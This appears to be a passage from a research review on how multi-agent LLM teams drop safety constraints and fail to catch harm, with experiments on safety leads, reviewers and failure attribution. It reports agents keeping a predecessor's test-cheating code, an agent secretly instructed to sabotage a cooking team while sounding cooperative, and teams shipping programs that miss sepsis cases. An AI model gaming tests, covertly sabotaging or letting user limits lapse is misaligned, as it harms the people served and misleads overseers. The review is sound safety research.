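Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, warn that comparisons between agent teams and a single agent usually change several things at once. A pipeline may reword the request, give a planner the chance to refuse it, and tell the next agent that the task is already approved. The effects of these changes can cancel out, so equal safety scores don't show that delegation had no effect.

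Independent work also supports the idea that constraints weaken as agents hand work on. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied cases in which one agent had correctly identified something that had to happen before work could continue. When the handoff compressed this finding or absorbed it into a plan, the next agent often treated the requirement as an optional caveat. The next agent respected the requirement every time if the handoff stated its status directly. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for delegated permissions, describes a similar pattern in which the user's goal survives each handoff but the user's limits weaken or disappear. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this constraint drift and notes that a constraint can still appear in the final explanation after it has stopped affecting what agents do.

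Groups of agents can also be stricter than one agent. In *CuriousTogether* (2026), single agents tended to judge the behaviour in difficult ethics questions acceptable, while groups that discussed the questions tended to judge it unacceptable. Those groups debated a question instead of dividing up a job, so no manager could leave the ethics out of a subtask. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found that agents serving different users did worse than one agent serving everyone, but those agents didn't share a goal.

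### Artificial trade-offs and the single-agent standard

The software jobs set cost and safety targets that no program could meet together. In the version of the sepsis job that Srinivasan and colleagues used, 28 of 100 test patients have sepsis, treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. If the program treats *n* patients, the average cost per patient is 500 + 35*n* dollars. Keeping that average within the $1,000 target allows at most 14 treatments, so even a perfect program would miss half the cases. Meeting the safety target requires catching at least 27 cases, which raises the average cost to at least $1,445.

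The news targets are even less realistic. The test set contains only 45 legitimate articles, so any list of 50 is at least 10% misinformation, twice the limit. The 50 most popular articles have about 4.3 million views, short of the 5 million target. The scores therefore show which goal an agent sacrifices when it can't meet either. The researchers designed these jobs to bring out a conflict between goals that real businesses also face, so the size of the gap can't indicate how often ordinary pipelines do harm. Shen and colleagues make the narrower claim that there are realistic cases in which a model follows its specification when working alone but not in a team.

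Dependence on model graders is a less serious weakness. It affects the size of the consulting gap, but the software results, which needed no grader, and the human ratings both went in the same direction.

It is harder to settle whether a single agent is the right standard. Srinivasan and colleagues use it because it shows how a fully informed and aligned decision-maker would handle the trade-off. This works well for the bank, where the single agent recognised the harm and offered an alternative, but less well for sepsis. Most single agents using Opus 4.5 chose a method that tended to treat every patient, which gives a nearly perfect ethics score at up to four times the target cost. A hospital might reasonably prefer a program that treats fewer patients and misses a few more cases.

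In the consulting comparison, the team both divided the work and revised its proposal over several rounds, while the single agent only imagined a discussion before writing. Some of the team's ethical decline may therefore come from repeatedly revising the proposal to suit the client. Testing a single agent that revised its work the same number of times would help separate the effect of revision from the effect of dividing the work.

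Some jobs have no single-agent baseline. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) notes that teams can do better than one agent when the material is too long for a single context. In those cases, an operator has to judge the team's result against the original request.

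## Experiments on review and assigned responsibility in agent teams

Shen and colleagues suspected that agents in a team check less because each assumes safety is another agent's job. Four of them tested this in a follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues), and tried twelve ways of making a team as safe as a single agent. They found that most of these, including every form of review, did not work reliably. The most reliable one gave the team a written safety specification and a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole result and authorized to change any part of it.

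### A manager and eight coders

The standard team had one project manager and eight coding agents, all running on the same Claude model. The manager read the task and the existing code, split the work into eight modules and handed one to each coder. The agents could not message each other, but they shared a folder of files, and any of them could have run the whole program to see how it behaved.

The teams worked on the sepsis and news jobs from the earlier study. No sepsis program could meet both of its targets, because the cost target left enough money to treat only half of the patients with sepsis. The safety score was the share of cases caught. The business score ran from 1 at an average cost of $500 per patient to 0 at $4,000, or 1 − *n*/100 for a program that treated *n* patients. Each treatment lowered the business score by 0.01, whether or not the patient had sepsis. A perfect program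 could have met the safety target with 27 treatments and a business score of 0.73. A program that treated every patient would have had a perfect safety score and a business score of 0.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Claude models, usually with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. They compared the teams with a range of single-agent scores. One end was the score of an ordinary agent, and the other was the score of an agent with two extra sentences in its instructions stressing that it was responsible for the safety of what it built. They widened the range to allow for sampling error. Several remedies also added safety wording to the team's instructions, so comparing the teams only with the ordinary agent could have made an effect of the wording look like an effect of the remedy.

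On sepsis, Mythos Preview's gap was 59 percentage points, or about 16 of the 28 patients with the condition. The gaps for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 were 36 and 35 points, and Sonnet 4.6 had almost none. On news recommendation, the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points, compared with 3 for Mythos Preview. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behavior from how the model behaves alone, or even from how a team of the same model behaved on another job.

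### The twelve remedies

The researchers changed the standard team in these ways:

- Group chat: all nine agents could post to a shared channel, where the manager first explained who was doing what.
- Review: a coder could finish a module only after a reviewer approved it. The reviewer was a separate agent paired with that coder, a fellow coder or the manager.
- Safety review: the same three arrangements, but the reviewers' instructions were to consider the whole system, test whether it was still safe and request changes if it wasn't.
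- Assigned responsibility: in one version, the manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead. In another, every coder's instructions made it personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. In the third, coders had to report any safety concern to the manager, who decided what to do.
- Safety document: before splitting up the work, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and shared it with every coder.
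- Safety document and safety lead together.

The table gives the change in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points, compared with the standard team.

| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +54.2 | +53.5 | +78.9 | +84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +15.9 | +15.8 | +23.1 | +29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | −2.8 | +7.3 | +37.6 | +36.1 |
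| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | +6.3 | +10.5 | −0.6 | +10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +5.3 | +15.9 | +19.1 |

Only the document and lead together reliably brought teams into the single-agent range. The lead alone was the next most effective, but its results were uneven with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. Group chat helped Mythos Preview a great deal but didn't help Opus 4.6. Neither kind of review reliably closed the gap, nor did making every coder responsible or sending concerns to the manager.

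An average can hide a few very bad runs, so the researchers also looked at the 10th percentile, the score that one run in ten falls below. The remedies ranked in much the same order on this measure, and the document and lead brought these poor runs back into the single-agent range too.

Appointing a safety lead adds no agents, because the manager gives the job to an existing coder, while separate reviewers add one agent per coder. But catching more cases costs the hospital money. The document and safety lead raised the share of cases caught by an average of 32 percentage points, or about nine patients. If each of those patients needed one extra treatment, the average cost would rise by $315 per patient.

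### Why a second agent's approval adds little

Safety review failed, which is surprising because the reviewers had instructions to think about the whole system. It may have failed because they still approved one module at a time, when the rest of the program might not have existed yet. A reviewer of the north folder at the building firm would have had the same difficulty.

Another possible reason is that agents rarely overrule each other. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how eight models from several companies use material from subordinates. In one test, an agent read a research paper and four reviews of it, then recommended whether a conference should accept the paper. A second agent with the same documents made the final decision. Three reviews were vague and argued against the conference's actual decision, while the fourth was specific and argued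 for it.

The second agent agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases. When instructed to override recommendations based only on counting votes, it still agreed in 891 of 939. Agreement alone doesn't prove that the second agent was careless, because two copies of a model reading the same documents will often reach the same conclusion. But if that is why they agreed, a second copy isn't much of a safeguard.

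The same models did much better when they could check a claim against a record. In simulations of real court cases, the researchers put a false procedural fact into one lawyer's argument and left the official record correct. The judge agents repeated the error as fact in only 111 of 3,832 rulings, though they may have remembered some of the cases from training. A reviewer may therefore be more useful when given something specific to compare, such as a program's test results and the required score, than when told only to look for problems.

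To report a concern to a manager, a coder must first notice a problem and then decide it is worth reporting. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models differ widely and unpredictably in when they pass a decision to a person. The thresholds of GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini, for example, were 38 percentage points apart. Giving models more time to reason and stating the penalty for each kind of mistake brought their decisions close to the best possible. But the models were making simple yes-or-no predictions, with penalties the researchers had fixed in advance.

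Putting one agent in charge is not enough. When Anthropic had large groups of agents build video games for 12 hours, appointing one as chief executive to assign the work made little difference, and the games were bad either way. That test was about product quality, not safety. The chief executive's role also differed from that of the safety lead, who had to make sure the finished system met a particular goal.

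### News recommendation and consulting

On news recommendation, combining the document and the lead again worked most reliably. It brought teams to within a few points of the single agent with every model except Opus 4.6, whose team stayed 8 points behind. The lead alone was much less useful than it had been on sepsis. It raised the average safety score by only 1.5 points, compared with 5.3 for the document alone, and lowered the score by 5.6 points with Opus 4.1. A safety lead therefore can't be relied on to work on every job without a written specification.

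The researchers also repeated the consulting experiment with a flat team of eleven agents and a twelve-agent hierarchy in which a partner delegated work through four managers. Instead of a safety lead, some teams had an ethics lead outside the chain of delegation, with authority over the whole team. With Opus 4.1, the ethics lead raised the ethics score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further.

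Opus 4.7 teams also scored lower on ethics than the single agent. With instructions that put business first, the gap was 0.81 points for the flat team and 0.95 for the hierarchy, on a seven-point scale. Scores were missing for 81 of the 150 single-agent runs in this comparison, mostly because calls to the grading model had failed. The researchers checked the result with a second grader, and separately with only the four scenarios that had complete data. The gap was between 0.5 and 1.2 points in these checks.

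The analysis left out runs that produced no proposal. In one set of 150 single-agent runs with Sonnet 4.6, up to 124 were left out because they had no proposal or lacked a score for another reason. If many of these agents refused the request, the comparison understates how much more cautious single agents were.

### Testing, noticing and fixing

To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of every run. For each agent, Claude recorded whether the agent had run the complete program on real data, whether it had seen the program harm patients and whether it had then tried to fix the problem. If an agent had seen harm, Claude also recorded whether it had said that a particular colleague should fix the problem, or had argued that the problem didn't need fixing. Claude had to quote the transcript for each positive answer.

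Teams of Mythos Preview agents tested the complete program less often than single agents, found harm less often and were less likely to fix the harm they found. Teams did worse even though a behaviour counted if any agent in the run did it, which gave a team nine chances and a single agent one. Across the five models, at least one agent saw harm in an average of 27% of standard team runs on sepsis. If the nine agents behaved independently, each would have seen harm about 3.4% of the time.

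The researchers then used a method called mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours could explain. The idea is to compare runs in which agents behaved alike. If single agents do better only because they test, notice and fix more often, their advantage should vanish when those behaviours are the same. The full regression was

safety score = model + arrangement + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂*D* + *b*₃*F*,

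where *T*, *D* and *F* are 1 if any agent tested the program, discovered harm or attempted a fix, and 0 otherwise. The researchers began with only the model and the arrangement, then added the behaviours one at a time. The table gives each arrangement's remaining advantage over the standard team on sepsis, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Before adding behaviours | After adding testing | After adding discovery | After adding fixing | Share explained |
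|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 18.4 | 16.8 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 19.7 | 18.2 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 25.5 | 24.2 | 12.0 | 62% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 15.3 | 15.4 | 14.4 | 6% |

The single agent's advantage fell from 24.1 points to 3.9, so 84% of it was explained. The remaining 3.9 points could be due to chance. The document's effect hardly changed, so it must have worked in some other way. Srinivasan and colleagues think the document made coders write more cautious modules, which would explain why it combines well with a safety lead, who improves testing and fixing.

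Testing was associated with a safety score 9.6 points higher, discovering harm with one 17.6 points lower, and attempting a fix with one 35.8 points higher. The coefficient for discovery is negative because agents can only discover harm if the program is doing badly. Compared with a run with none of these behaviours, a run in which agents tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it would score 27.8 points higher. A run in which they tested it and found harm but didn't try to fix it would score 8 points lower.

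Most of the reduction came when the researchers added fixing. An agent can't fix harm it never saw, so "no attempted fix" also covers every run in which nobody noticed a problem. The reduction therefore doesn't mean that most teams saw the harm and ignored it.

#### How far to trust the 84%

The researchers assigned arrangements at random, so the differences between arrangements are causal. They point out that the share explained by testing, discovery and fixing isn't causal in the same way, because the agents chose whether to do these things. A generally careful run might include more testing and also produce a program that treats more patients, even if the testing didn't cause more patients to be treated. A better test would force some teams to run the finished program and leave everything else unchanged.

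The annotating model also received each run's final result before the transcripts. Its instructions were not to reason backwards from the result and to answer no when the evidence was unclear. It might still have identified attempted fixes more readily in runs that ended well, which would exaggerate the share explained.

On news recommendation, the same analysis explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage (2 of 12.4 points), and this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Agents discovered harm in only 7% of standard team runs, so they seldom had anything to fix. Safety scores were higher and less varied than on sepsis, and depended more on which model the team used. Testing, discovery and fixing consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

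Most of the gap on news must therefore have another cause. The choice of method is a plausible one, since most teams in the earlier study left out the fixed safeguards that single agents usually added. A team can make that choice at the start, before there is anything to test.

### Whether this is diffusion of responsibility

In Darley and Latané's experiment, all the students heard the same seizure and had the same opportunity to help, and only the number of other listeners changed. The agent experiments changed both the number of agents and the work assigned to each. A single agent had the whole job, while each coder had one module and worked with eight other agents. A coder that ignored the rest of the program may have been leaving it to the others or following its instructions.

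Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, because an agent that changes others' work without being asked can also cause harm. They use "diffusion of responsibility" to describe a behavior, in which agents in a team fail to prevent harm that they would have prevented alone, so obedience to a narrow task can be one of its causes. An operator still needs to know whether the cause is obedience or reliance on colleagues, because wider instructions would address obedience but might not affect reliance.

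The team in which every coder was responsible comes closest to testing whether narrow instructions fully explain the gap. Each coder was told to fix any safety problem it saw in the complete system, whichever module the problem came from. This did not reliably close the gap, though it should have worked at least as well as appointing one lead if narrow instructions were the whole explanation. Eight agents with a shared duty achieved less than one agent with a similar duty, as diffusion of responsibility would predict. But the reason may be more practical, since a coder that finishes early has no complete program to test, while a lead has a reason to come back at the end.

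It seems less likely that the agents were deliberately waiting for a colleague to act. Running the program on the training data takes a single command, and in the volunteer's dilemma a team with a shared goal rarely neglects a check that takes so little effort.

#### Missing information

Ignorance of the overall goal is a poor explanation for the coders' lack of testing. All the coders had a safety document that described the goal, and it hardly changed how often they tested the program or discovered harm. A lack of other information could still have played a part, since a coder that never ran the program didn't know it was missing sepsis cases, but the coder could have found this out by running it.

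*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which analyzed traces from other multi-agent systems, also found that agents failed to use information more often than they failed to share it. Agents accepted weak reasoning or ignored good evidence in 156 traces, and withheld relevant information from other agents in 29. The true difference may be smaller, since a bad argument is easier to spot in a transcript than a fact that no agent mentioned.

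#### Added caution

Some of the improvement may come from teams becoming more cautious rather than better at checking their work. Neither the sepsis safety score nor the annotating model counted unnecessary treatment as harm. In 31% of the sepsis runs, the program caught every case, which it could have done by treating every patient. With Mythos Preview, teams with the document and lead caught 25 percentage points more of the cases than the ordinary single agent, which may mean they also treated more healthy patients.

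### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude, but other researchers have measured similar behaviour in models from many companies. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 240 tasks in small teams. They scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone with all the facts, so failures were more likely to reflect poor teamwork than a lack of ability.

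Some tasks contained a problem that no one had been assigned to handle. In one, a supplier warned a university purchasing team that prices would rise by 9% on Monday, and a colleague on leave had an order worth £18,640 planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra looked through the team's queue, found the order and placed it early, saving £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times but protected only its own orders and never opened the queue.

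Most failures of initiative were like this one. In a closer study of six models, the model had not noticed the problem in 88 of 91 failures. When a model did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. Darley and Latané's students, by contrast, all heard the seizure. Workload also affected the results. Three closed models took the initiative in 92% of runs on quiet days and 72% on busy ones, when they had more work of their own.

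These results suggest that a coder may overlook an unsafe program because it is busy with its own module, even if it doesn't expect anyone else to check. They don't rule out diffusion of responsibility, because an agent might look around the workspace less when other agents are present. Testing this would require giving an agent the same workspace and workload with and without other agents. Wu and colleagues' solo runs don't provide this test, because the model had all the facts from the start and didn't need to look for them.

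Agents were less willing to act when the problem was in another agent's work. Some tasks began after a weaker model had cheated on a test or written a false record, and the new model had to find and repair the damage. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded in 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code. The model had often pointed out the cheat but kept it anyway.

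Showing the new model exactly what its predecessor had changed helped much more with one problem than with a similar one. An improperly edited test survived in 17 of 18 runs without this information and in only 1 with it. But when the earlier model had written special code to pass a faulty test, that code survived in 22 of 24 runs without the information and 16 with it. Giving a safety lead explicit authority to change anybody's work may help with the second problem, though these tasks didn't test that.

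#### Experiments that use the same name for something else

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested whether a model would abandon a correct answer after reading that other models had agreed on a wrong one. With two simulated colleagues, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on one set of questions and from 98% to 9% on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the false consensus in every condition. GPT-5.4's behavior is closer to conformity than to diffusion of responsibility, because the model had to answer the question itself. A safety lead might give in to the same pressure if all the coders told it the program was fine.

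*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents' statements about responsibility had little connection to how much they changed their decisions to suit a partner. Researchers should therefore trust records of what agents did, such as running a test or editing a file, more than agents' claims that a colleague is to blame.

Psychological effects in models can also depend on small details of the prompt. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that some classic effects appeared only when the prompt named the original experiment. Its planned bystander test has not yet been run.

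### The cost of making every agent vigilant

An obvious response to agents overlooking problems is to tell them all to watch each other more closely. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, tested this with teams of four GPT-5.4 Mini agents in a fast cooking game. In most of the 720 games, one agent had secret instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time while sounding cooperative. The other agents couldn't change its behaviour, so they had to work around it.

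The other agents named the faulty one in at least 88% of games for each kind of fault. Just naming it was less useful than also describing the problem in the same message, for example by saying that the tomatoes were already in the pot. Such messages appeared in 61% of games when the faulty agent promised one thing and did another, and output recovered afterwards. When it left ingredients in inconvenient places, such messages appeared in only 31% of games, and output did not clearly recover. These are correlations, and a problem that is easy to describe may also be easier to work around.

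Telling agents to identify whoever was causing trouble helped with the misplaced ingredients, the hardest problem. But in teams with no faulty agent, the same instruction reduced the number of soups served by 37.5%. Watching teammates took time away from cooking, and the game lasted only three minutes. A coding team has no such time limit, so the loss would probably be smaller there.

Xie and colleagues found a milder version of this drawback. When agents were told to weigh arguments instead of counting votes, they followed a vague majority 28% of the time, down from 48%. They also became less likely to follow a majority that had given specific reasons for the conference's real decision, doing so 91% of the time instead of 99%. Heo and colleagues recommend directing vigilance at particular problems instead of raising it everywhere. Having a safety lead does something similar, because one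 agent checks the whole system while the other seven work on their modules.

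## Studies of recorded runs: how errors travel and whether their source can be found

When Srinivasan and colleagues analysed their sepsis runs, they already knew how each team had worked and how many patients its program had missed. A developer whose pipeline has failed usually has only one bad result and a long record of messages. Researchers have used such records to classify failures, to measure how often one agent repairs or spoils another's work, and to look for the step at which a run went wrong. Finding that step is the hardest of the three tasks. The best method in an October 2026 comparison still identifies the wrong step at least half of the time on a widely used test.

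### Kinds of failure

Much of this research builds on a classification of failures that Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They collected traces (recorded runs) from seven popular software frameworks for building agent teams. Human experts read about 150 traces closely and sorted the failures into 14 types. Different experts usually gave the same trace the same labels (their agreement was 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance). A language model then applied the labels to 1,642 traces.

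The 14 types fall into three groups. The table gives each group's share of the failures in the full set and in a smaller set of 210 traces.

| Group | Examples | 1,642 traces | 210 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring the task's instructions, repeating steps, losing the conversation history | 44.2% | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting a conversation, withholding information, ignoring a colleague's message | 32.3% | 36.9% |
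| Verification | Stopping too early, checking too little or wrongly | 23.5% | 21.3% |

Better checking might prevent more than the quarter or so of failures classed as checking problems, because a good final check might also have caught many of the failures in the other two groups. The labels describe what went wrong, and a run can have several of them, but they don't show which change would have prevented the failure.

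The percentages are also out of date. They come from models such as GPT-4o and from frameworks that were popular at the time. One of these frameworks, HyperAgent, failed on 74.7% of the software problems in the SWE-Bench Lite benchmark, but that figure can't be used to estimate how often a current coding tool fails.

Newer studies have changed how failures are classified more than they have updated the numbers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* based its classification on 3,211 failed discussions about medicine, finance, coding and other subjects. Discussions failed more often because the group did not correct a mistake or made a poor collective decision than because of isolated mistakes in the first round. Many failures appeared only after agents had read each other's answers. This fits the experiments in which agents withheld or abandoned correct minority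 views. The findings may apply less to pipelines, where agents do different parts of a job and may never discuss the same question.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that hold private information and act for different people. It argues that three of the 14 failure types (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) depend on a shared process and don't arise when each agent has its own context. That seems too strong for repeated steps, since an agent can repeat steps by itself.

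A case study in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is closer to an ordinary pipeline, with agents working in sequence to estimate a probability. Later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the pipeline produced a confident estimate anyway.

### How often agents repair or spoil each other's work

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, recorded the answer after every stage to measure how often a later agent corrects an earlier one's error, which a classification can't show. Three agents worked on 673 multiple-choice questions covering general exams (AGIEval), programming (PythonIO) and logic (LogiQA). A planner answered first, an executor answered after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic gave the final answer after seeing both. Barrak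 filled the roles with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight combinations.

A stage repairs an answer if it turns a wrong one into a right one, and harms it if it does the opposite. The planner here did not write a plan in the usual sense, so its error rate is just the share of first answers that were wrong:

| Planner | AGIEval | PythonIO | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
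| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.4% | 3.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 11.0% | 28.6% |

Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of failure. The results suggest that the choice of models for the later roles also matters a great deal. GPT-4o was the planner in two of the combinations. When it was also the executor and critic, the final error rate was 22.8% on AGIEval, 11.0% on PythonIO and 28.6% on LogiQA, and the two later stages barely reduced errors on PythonIO and LogiQA. When Claude was the executor and Gemini the critic, the error rates were 9.1%, 0.8% and 19.4%.

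The rule for assigning blame also counts against the planner. If all three agents are wrong, the planner gets the blame, even though the other two read the original question and could have answered it. If later agents saw only their own subtasks, they would have less chance to recover from a bad plan, and the first stage could matter more than it did here.

Repairs and harm looked like this, as shares of all the questions a model handled in that role:

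| Model | Executor repaired | Executor harmed | Critic repaired | Critic harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.0% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.3% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.3% |

Barrak describes these figures as totals across all experiments, but they correspond to whole numbers of questions only if they come from AGIEval alone (e.g. 79 repairs in 789 questions for Claude as executor). They also understate how well Gemini repaired errors, because it had fewer to repair. If each planner made the same number of mistakes in all its combinations, Claude repaired about 49% of the wrong answers it received as executor, Gemini 14% and GPT-4o 8%.

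Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because Claude followed each of the three models once, while Gemini followed itself in two of its three combinations. A model that has just got a question wrong is likely to get it wrong again, so part of Claude's advantage may come from checking other models' work more often.

Barrak also compared these pipelines with simpler ones that lacked a structured handoff. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on PythonIO was 61.4% in the simple pipeline and 97.6% in the structured one. The handoff can't explain most of this gap, because Claude's first answers in the structured pipelines were already 96% correct before it had received anything from another agent. Claude had scored 53.5% when working alone under the ordinary prompt, so a difference in how the prompts asked for answers seems a more likely cause.

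### A simple model of errors in a pipeline

Repair and harm can be combined to predict whether another stage is worth having. Suppose that a share *e* of the work reaching a stage is wrong. The stage repairs a share *r* of the wrong work and spoils a share *h* of the correct work. The error rate afterwards is

*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*h*.

The first term is the errors that survive and the second is the new ones. Take some invented values: 20% of the work is wrong, and a reviewer repairs 15% of errors and spoils 5% of correct work. The error rate becomes

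0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.21.

The reviewer has slightly raised the error rate. It is three times as likely to fix a wrong item as to spoil a correct one, but there are four times as many correct items. A second reviewer with the same rates raises the error rate to about 0.218, and more reviewers move it towards 0.25.

That limit is *h*/(*r* + *h*), the error rate at which repairs and new errors balance. A stage helps only if the error rate of the work it receives is above this limit. So a reviewer that improves a weak agent's work can make a strong agent's work worse while behaving in the same way.

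Barrak's data give a rough example. As executor on AGIEval, GPT-4o repaired about 8.5% of wrong answers and spoiled about 1.8% of right ones, so it would break even if around 18% of the answers it received were wrong. About 27% were wrong, and it reduced this to 26%. If it had received Gemini's first answers, of which only 7.4% were wrong, the same rates would have increased the share of wrong answers.

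The model assumes that *r* and *h* stay the same from stage to stage, which probably overstates how many errors a chain of reviewers will catch. Reviewers catch the easy errors first, and a second copy of a model will tend to miss whatever the first copy missed. The rates also depend on the information available at each stage, and *r* may fall close to zero if a reviewer gets only a summary.

The model also treats every error as equally serious and every item as either right or wrong. A stage that introduces many spelling mistakes but prevents one disastrous payment may be well worth having. In the model, a reviewer also cannot send work back or stop the run.

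It covers only a single piece of work passed from agent to agent. Its biggest omission is role-specialised pipelines, in which agents produce different pieces that have to fit together. The building firm's payment agents would each have had an error rate of zero, yet the firm would still have broken its sign-off rule.

### How errors grow under different kinds of coordination

How a team of agents is arranged may affect how far errors spread. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, keeping the tools and total computation the same.

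In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs the agents over several rounds and checks their results before combining them. In a decentralised team, the agents debate. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents.

The paper's best-known finding is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. Those figures don't mean that teams fail 17.2 or 4.4 times as often as a single agent. The single agents failed on 53% of tasks, so no team could have failed even twice as often. Kim and colleagues use two different measures:

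- Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's.
- Trace-level amplification is an estimate, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work results from failures of coordination.

The headline figures measure amplification at the trace level. Kim and colleagues put task-level amplification at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The task-level values in the last column below are slightly lower because they are calculated from the average success rates.

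| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

A result in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) helps show what a large ratio of failure rates would require. Suppose *n* agents do separate subtasks, each fails independently with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the result. The chance of a ruined result is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is at most *np*. With four agents each failing 5% of the time, that chance is 18.5%, or 3.7 times the rate for one agent. If an orchestrator catches three-quarters of the errors, it falls to 4.9%. Kim and colleagues' main experiments used at most four agents, so under these assumptions a ratio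 of 17.2 would be impossible.

The exact meaning of the 17.2 figure is unclear. By definition it reflects coordination failures, but independent agents don't coordinate, and Kim and colleagues recorded no such failures for them. They also used the same value for each arrangement on every benchmark. In their regression predicting performance, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own (*p* = 0.66), and they concluded that coordination overhead explained the differences better.

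The counts of particular errors are more useful for designing a pipeline. Agents in independent teams failed to use a fact already established in the run in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% in centralised teams and 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Centralised teams also contradicted themselves less often. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had more complicated communication rules.

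An orchestrator that checks results seems to catch some errors. But centralised teams solved no more tasks than single agents, because coordination used up part of the budget. The teams needed 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

Whether this was worth it depended on the task. In financial analysis, agents could research regulation, company filings and operations separately, and the centralised team's score rose from 0.35 to 0.63. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, the score fell from 0.57 to 0.28. One agent looked up a recipe that was instantly available and another checked an inventory that everybody could see, so only one agent did necessary work. All these scores measure task completion, so they can't show which arrangement is safest.

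### Finding the agent and the step

Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step responsible for a particular failure, which a developer can't learn from the whole pipeline's error rate. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined the problem and created a test for it in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, and most later work uses both the definition and the test.

They define the cause by asking what would have happened otherwise. Take a failed run, replace one agent's mistaken action with a correct one, and let the later steps adjust. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was a decisive error. With *Z* equal to 1 for failure and 0 for success, *τ* for the original run and *τ*′ for the corrected one, a decisive error satisfies

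*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause.

The Who&When test contains 184 failed runs on questions that require research or the use of tools. A program designed the agent teams for 126 runs, which last at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that people designed by hand, and can last 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours finding the decisive error in each run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers and settled those by discussion.

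Zhang and colleagues asked language models to do the same job in three ways: reading the whole record at once, reading it step by step and stopping at the first decisive mistake they noticed, or repeatedly choosing which half of the record contained the mistake. Agent accuracy is how often a method names the right agent, and step accuracy is how often it names the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent usually acts many times in a run, so a method can name the right agent for the wrong reason.

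Reading everything at once with GPT-4o identified the right agent most often, 53.5% of the time on average, but did worse than random guessing at finding the decisive step. Reading step by step found that step most often, 14.2% of the time. In the longest runs, all three methods found almost no decisive steps. On the Magentic-One runs, choosing an agent by reading everything at once and then searching only that agent's actions step by step raised step accuracy to 12.3%, from 7.9% for step-by-step reading alone. This combination used about 149,000 tokens per run.

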